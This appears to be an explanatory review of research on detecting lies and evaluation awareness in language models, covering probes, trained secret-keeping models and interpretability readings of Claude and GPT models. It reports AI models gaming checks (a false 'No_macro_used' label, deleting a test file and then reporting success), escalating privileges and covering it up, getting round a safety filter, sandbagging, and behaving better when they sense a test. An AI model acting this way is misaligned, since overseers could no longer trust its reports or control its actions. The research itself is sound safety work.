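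Probes trained on contrasting instructions have a better chance of detecting misleading truths, because their training examples contain no finished falsehoods. They respond to something about how the model is behaving, which could also be present when it misleads with a true statement. In the tests by Natarajan and colleagues, the probe for evasion scored 0.999 on examples in which the model followed an instruction to be evasive. Several other probes also did well on those examples, so evasion may be easy to recognise when a prompt asks for it. The scores of the probes for partial truths, concealment and outright lies were moderately correlated with each other, at about 0.53 on average. This suggests that the probes share some signal, but not enough for a probe for lies to replace the others.

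Conversely, a statement can be false without any intent to deceive. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found that their dishonesty probes did not work on TruthfulQA, a set of correct and incorrect answers to factual questions, without an instruction to be dishonest. They suggest that the model wasn't trying to deceive anyone when it processed the incorrect answers. If so, a deception detector should not distinguish them from the correct ones. The result could equally mean that the probes only work when such an instruction is present.

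### Lies that contradict a verified belief

To test a lie detector properly, researchers need to know that the model believes something other than what it says. A model trained to deny a secret may have come to believe the denial, or may produce it as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of public models trained to hide something, including those in *AuditBench*, and found limited evidence that most of them held the hidden beliefs. A detector that doesn't flag such a model as lying could therefore be correct.

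The researchers therefore trained 13 models from two 27-billion-parameter versions of Alibaba's Qwen. Each model reasons openly about its secret, then denies it in its answer. One believes that its user is female. It uses feminine forms when asked to translate a first-person English sentence into French. When asked directly about the user's sex, it reasons that it knows, then replies that it has no information. The researchers discarded any reply in which the reasoning showed no clear sign of the belief.

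They also checked whether the beliefs affected answers to new kinds of question. The two versions of Qwen with a belief about the user's gender acted on it in 60% and 78% of cases. Models trained to do badly at mathematics in English reasoned about doing so on 94% of new problems, including some disguised as interview puzzles. A model can often answer such questions without using the belief, so a score below 100% isn't necessarily a failure.

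Cooney and colleagues compared detectors on these models and on prompted lies. One was a probe built by the 2025 method. For another, the "did you lie" probe, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and read the activation vector at its yes or no. They trained this probe on models that lied and then either confessed or kept lying. For a third detector, they asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in how likely it was to say yes to each. They set the thresholds for all three to give 1% false alarms on ordinary chat.

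| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained models | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| "Did you lie" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

A balanced accuracy of 0.52 is barely above chance. If the standard probe's false-alarm rate had stayed at 1%, it would have caught only about 5% of the lies. Its AUROC of 0.75 shows that lies still tended to score higher than honest replies. But the threshold set on ordinary chat was wrong for these conversations, and an auditor without known lies from the same model would have no good way to correct it.

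Training isn't the only reason for the drop. The researchers also told an unaltered Qwen model to hide what it knew about the user's gender. The standard probe did no better than guessing on this model either, so it seems unable to detect this kind of lie. The "did you lie" probe scored 0.85, which suggests that training caused its drop.

GPT-5.5 Pro had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained models when it read both their answers and their reasoning. The researchers had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning, so this result doesn't prove that reading is the better method. Lies that the reasoning didn't reveal would be harder to catch by reading.

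Earlier tests were also discouraging. *Liars' Bench* (Kretschmar et al., 2025) contains honest and deceptive replies from six scenarios in which models were either prompted or trained to lie. Cooney and colleagues report that standard probes and the unrelated-questions method performed close to chance in many of its settings. But the benchmark's labels may partly explain these results. In one setting, where models answer questions about dangerous subjects under pressure, 34% of the replies labelled as lies were classified differently by a model used to check the labels.

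Encouragingly, all four detectors, including the model that read the reasoning, tended to do better on prompted lies when the model being tested was more capable. The 31 models tested ranged from 2 billion to about a trillion parameters. The researchers think a detector could already help as one of several auditing tools, but that high-confidence claims about what a model believes are far out of reach. Training a model against a detector can weaken that detector, and none of these results include such training.

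Cooney and colleagues describe a circular problem that better benchmarks will face. To include a lie in a test, researchers must first show that the model believes otherwise, which is itself a form of lie detection. The tests therefore contain only lies that some method can already expose, and a detector's score doesn't measure how many it would catch of the lies that no existing method can expose.

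## Observation of frontier models before release

The lies in probe benchmarks come from models that researchers prompted or trained to lie. Before releasing a new model, a developer has to judge how it behaves when nobody has told it to lie. Developers usually put the model in staged situations and read its replies and its written reasoning, or chain of thought. This evidence is misleading if the model leaves something important out of its reasoning, or if it recognises that the situation is staged and behaves better than it otherwise would.

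### Reasoning that leaves things out

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it reported that the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on evaluations, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being caught.

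Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI told the model to hide what it was doing. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra conceals reasoning inside innocent-looking text, and its other evaluations suggest that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. So Astra can keep things out of its chain of thought, but the tests don't show that it does so for its own purposes. OpenAI still concluded that developers need ways to audit a model beyond reading its chain of thought. OpenAI's overview describes monitoring Astra's text and actions but doesn't mention reading its activations.

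Future models may write down even less of their reasoning. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses looped transformers, a design that runs the same layers several times. The safety experts it interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies extending the technique until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. Such a model would do more of its work in activations rather than text, so developers would depend more on tools that read activations.

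### A blackmail test that the model recognised

Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder (NLA) on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe one test of whether the model will blackmail an engineer to save itself. In a simulated setting, the model learns that the engineer, Kyle, is going to shut it down and that he is having an affair. In their example, Opus 4.6 did not blackmail Kyle, and its reasoning never mentioned that the situation might be staged. But the NLA produced the explanation "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

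The model's restraint is reassuring only if it would have acted the same way in a real situation. A model may behave differently when it internally represents that it is being tested, whether or not its output mentions the test. Researchers call this evaluation awareness.

To find out how common this was, the researchers used seven evaluations of Opus 4.6's behaviour and nine of its abilities. They picked 50 random tokens from the model's side of each transcript, generated an NLA explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. If any of the 50 did, the transcript counted as aware. By this measure, more than 5% of transcripts were aware on 10 of the 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never mentioned a test in its text. The blackmail evaluation was the only one where the model's text mentioned a test in more than 5% of transcripts.

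The researchers chose 5% because the same method flagged 2 of 50 transcripts (4%) from real coding sessions, both of them conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in ordinary coding could be from about 0.5% to 14%. A single flagged explanation is also enough to count a transcript as aware, so a grader that wrongly flagged one explanation in 1,000 would flag about 5% of transcripts. An evaluation that barely exceeds 5% may therefore be no different from ordinary use.

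The method can also miss known cases of awareness. On the blackmail evaluation, the model wrote about being tested more often than the NLA detected it. This is partly because 50 tokens are a small sample of a reply that runs to thousands. But the explanations didn't mention a test even for tokens right next to where the model had written about one. This was the only evaluation with many known cases, so the NLA may well have missed cases in the others too, where nobody knows how many there were.

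### Checking a belief that nobody can observe

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed things that should strengthen or weaken that belief, then checked whether the NLA's readings changed accordingly.

The researchers compared evaluations with real use. Awareness of being tested was low in the real conversations, including those Anthropic had flagged for harmful content or attempts to get around the model's safety training. As another check, the researchers steered the model towards or away from a direction representing being tested. On all six evaluations they tried, steering towards it raised the NLA's readings and steering away lowered them.

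They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question about identifying an unknown compound became a request from a chemist who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help working out which of four it was. The readings were lower or unchanged on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

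The steering result is the least convincing of the three. The researchers found the direction by comparing prompts that said the model was being tested with prompts that didn't, so an NLA that only detected the topic of testing would have responded in the same way. The rewritten prompts are better evidence because neither version of the chemistry question mentions a test. The NLA might still be responding to the format of an exam question, although the researchers designed their grader to ignore explanations that only described the format.

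Together, the checks support the claim that the readings rise and fall with the model's belief, but they don't give the readings an absolute meaning. For example, if the NLA flags 20% of transcripts, that doesn't mean the model assigns a 20% probability to being in a test.

Asking the model afterwards whether the conversation was an evaluation would take far fewer resources than using the NLA. The researchers still prefer the NLA because the question might lead the model to notice clues it had missed earlier, and because a deceptive model might not answer honestly.

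### A false label in a script

A case from the training of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released to a limited group of partners in April 2026, comes closer to deception. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a task that the model had to complete without macros, Python or scripts. The model used macros anyway, and at the top of its script it set a variable that did nothing, "No_macro_used", to "True". Its written reasoning didn't mention a grader. The NLA explanations on the line defining the variable included "trick to obscure intent from code-checking heuristics".

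Anyone who read the script could have seen that the label was false. The NLA's explanations added a possible motive: to fool an automated checker. If that is right, the model made a false statement to give the checker a false belief, which closely fits the definition of deception. But the only evidence for this motive is the explanations themselves, and Anthropic didn't test whether the model's awareness of a grader affected what it wrote.

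In a second case, the model had to make five failing tests pass without modifying any test files. Its fix broke another test, so it deleted that test's file, reasoning that removing a file is different from modifying one. It then reported success without mentioning the deletion. The explanations referred to a grader on about 10% of tokens, including a worry about being "penalized for deleting tests". A dictionary feature for knowingly breaking rules was active during the deletion, but no feature for graders was. Anthropic trusts the explanations because there were so many of them, and suspects that its dictionary was too small to include a feature for graders. But the system prompt had told the model that most of its reward came from passing the tests, so some of the references to grading may reflect the prompt.

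### Watching features during training

Anthropic also monitored dictionary features while training Mythos Preview. It chose features related to reward hacking (getting a high score without doing the task properly), unsafe behaviour, deception, evaluation awareness and distress, along with others found in earlier investigations. It repeatedly sampled transcripts from training and flagged any in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% compared with a reference set.

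Such a threshold flags a lot of harmless text. If 20 unrelated features each flag 1% of harmless transcripts, together they flag about 18%. Claude therefore sorted the flagged transcripts into groups, removed those in which the model had only been reading about the concept or writing fiction, and picked out the groups with concerning behaviour. People then reviewed the worst of them. This removes many of the false alarms that make deception features hard to use, but Anthropic gives no estimate of how many real problems the features or the sorting missed.

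The monitoring found misbehaviour. A feature for strategic manipulation was active while the model searched the computer's files for the grading criteria, which it eventually found. Features for snooping and for bypassing security were active when it got around the limits of a web browser task to run other commands. In a third case, a bug left the model without a tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead. A feature for guilt over wrongdoing was active as it considered doing this. Anthropic sometimes fixed training problems it found this way, but it never trained the model to keep these features inactive.

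A few early versions of the model also covered up what they had done. In one coding session, the model lacked permission to edit some files, so it found a way to inject code that would run with privileges the model wasn't supposed to have. It designed the code to disable itself afterwards and added a comment explaining that this would keep later file comparisons tidy. Anthropic calls that explanation technically plausible, but a feature for strategic manipulation was active as the model ran the cleanup commands, and the NLA's output described a "cleanup to avoid detection".

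This is probably the best example of activations revealing something that the text disguised. Nobody had staged it, unlike the lies in the Secret Hitler game, and features for concealment were active when the model concealed something. It lacks a comparison with ordinary cleanup code, which would show whether the same features are also active when a model has nothing to hide.

In another session, a safety filter stopped the model from putting a dangerous permissions setting into a script. The model agreed that the filter was right, then left a place in the script where the user could add the setting. Features for evasion and secrecy were active while it wrote this plan, but the NLA explanations suggested that the model considered the workaround legitimate, with phrases such as "deferring the flag to the user is the right call". Anthropic concluded that the features tracked getting around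 a check, not a belief that doing so was wrong. A monitor using only the features would have treated this session much like the cover-up.

The same investigation shows how hard it can be to use a feature to fix a model's behaviour. In a session where the model searched for login credentials it had not been given, Anthropic steered it with a feature for unsafe and risky code. Turning the feature down reduced the searching, as expected, but so did turning it up, because the model then flagged the task as unsafe and refused. The feature seems to represent both the risky action and the fact that it is bad. Anthropic also struggled to use features to explain why some kinds of misbehaviour had become more common during training. In some cases, a simple text search of the training data found examples that had reinforced the behaviour.

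### Suppressing the awareness of a test

If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, it should behave worse when researchers suppress that suspicion. Anthropic tested this on an early version of Mythos Preview. By comparing pairs of prompts, the company found one direction for recognising a test, one for being monitored, and one for behaving differently when observed. It steered the model away from each direction in turn during simulated conversations designed to bring out bad behaviour. As a control, it steered with directions from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it.

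Misaligned behaviour increased moderately, mostly because the model cooperated more with users who wanted to misuse it. Scores for deceiving users rose slightly, but no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Even with this steering, the model misbehaved less than Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 did without steering.

Anthropic had found much the same with Opus 4.6 and offered two interpretations, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, his review of the model's system card. The first is that the model might be more willing to help with misuse outside tests. The second is that suspecting a test might be part of how the model recognises misuse, in which case it would be just as suspicious of a real attempt. Mowshowitz says it shouldn't be hard to find out which is right.

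If the second interpretation were correct, signs of test awareness should also be common in real conversations with people attempting misuse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues included such conversations among their NLA controls and found little awareness in them. This is some evidence for the first, more worrying interpretation, although the NLA could have missed some awareness, as it did on the blackmail evaluation.

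Neither interpretation implies that the model is deceiving its testers. It can represent a situation as a test and still answer honestly. To deceive them, it would have to behave differently in tests in order to mislead them about itself. The steering experiments can show that its behaviour depends on representing a test, but not that it aims to mislead. In one example from Mythos Preview, a user of a fictional darknet market asked the model to buy highly enriched uranium. It refused, citing the dangers of nuclear proliferation, while the NLA's output described a safety evaluation. The model may well have represented both the test and the danger, and refused because of the danger.

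### How much awareness there is

Estimates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on whether the count is of replies, conversations or full investigations. Anthropic used an NLA to read Mythos Preview's activations just before each of its replies in the simulated conversations. Clear signs of awareness, mostly unspoken, appeared in 7.6% of replies, and ambiguous signs in another 9.4%. Some unspoken awareness appeared in about 29% of conversations and in most full investigations, which can include many conversations. In real coding sessions, only 7 of about 2,700 replies showed signs of awareness. Anthropic also built a simpler detector from the average difference between prompts that mentioned a test and prompts that didn't. Its results agreed only weakly with the NLA's, so at least one of the two is a poor measure of awareness.

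Later models seem to recognise tests more often. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5's internal representations largely distinguish evaluations from real use, with only modest effects on its behaviour so far. Anthropic again found significant awareness of being tested in Claude Mythos 5, which the model did not always express. It also found that the model was aware of overstepping when it took reckless actions for a user.

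Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from the simulated conversations, and a judge scored the results from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the tools' readings connected the model's awareness of being tested to a concrete choice it made.

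| Model | Transcripts scoring 6 or more for evaluation awareness |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

These figures come from *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026). The post criticises Anthropic for saying little or nothing about how the awareness changes the model's behaviour, including whether the behaviour gets better or worse. The criticism is fair, because a judge's opinion that awareness shaped a choice cannot replace changing the awareness and measuring what happens.

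An outside test gives a rough idea of the effect without using activations. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) tested models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, and added one line to the prompt saying that it was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the share of attempts in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut fell from 34% to 7%, while the share for Fable 5.1 fell only from 57% to 53%. peralice describes the findings as very tentative, and the comparison covers a single environment. The added line might also work as a reminder to behave well. But if Fable 5.2 already suspected a test in some of the attempts without the line, 34% underestimates how often it would cheat in real use.

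The post also describes a lie that the author nearly missed. Fable 5.2 claimed that its solutions used slightly different numbers from those in its code, and its account was so convincing that the grader's accusations of cheating at first looked like bugs. Comparing the claim with the code was enough to expose the lie.

### What the findings changed

The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was Anthropic's first to use tools from mechanistic interpretability, according to the company. Evaluation awareness soon affected what Anthropic was willing to publish. Simon Willison (2025) quotes the system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which left out the full results of tests involving blackmail, murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often said it was being tested. Anthropic expected that the model was also aware of this when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent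 how it would behave in real situations.

The readings have had less visible influence on Anthropic's overall judgement of risk. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic rated the risk from misalignment as very low, though higher than for earlier models. It held the model back from general release mainly because of its hacking abilities. With Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its risk rating from very low to low. It attributed the change to incidents in cybersecurity evaluations, which involved its models' behaviour rather than readings of their activations.

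*Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Anthropic again rated the risk as low for the 5.2 models. Anthropic acknowledged that these models voice suspicion that they are being tested more often than any other recent Claude model, which makes their behavior in real use harder to predict. Anthropic relies on interpretability along with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and outside testing.

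Nearly all of this evidence comes from Anthropic's work on its own models. The company chose which transcripts to describe and often used Claude to sort or grade them. Some cases came from early versions, which may behave differently from the released model. OpenAI has studied features for misaligned personas, but its safety overview for Astra includes no comparable readings. Help Net Security names the UK AI Security Institute, METR and Frontier Design as outside testers of the 5.2 models, but does not mention whether they could read activations, which they would need to do to repeat Anthropic's measurements.

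Developers could at least publish how often their tools miss a model's awareness of being tested even when the model states it. They could collect transcripts in which a model openly says it is being tested, run the tools on other parts of those transcripts, and count how many the tools fail to flag. The true miss rate could be higher, because unspoken awareness might be harder to detect.
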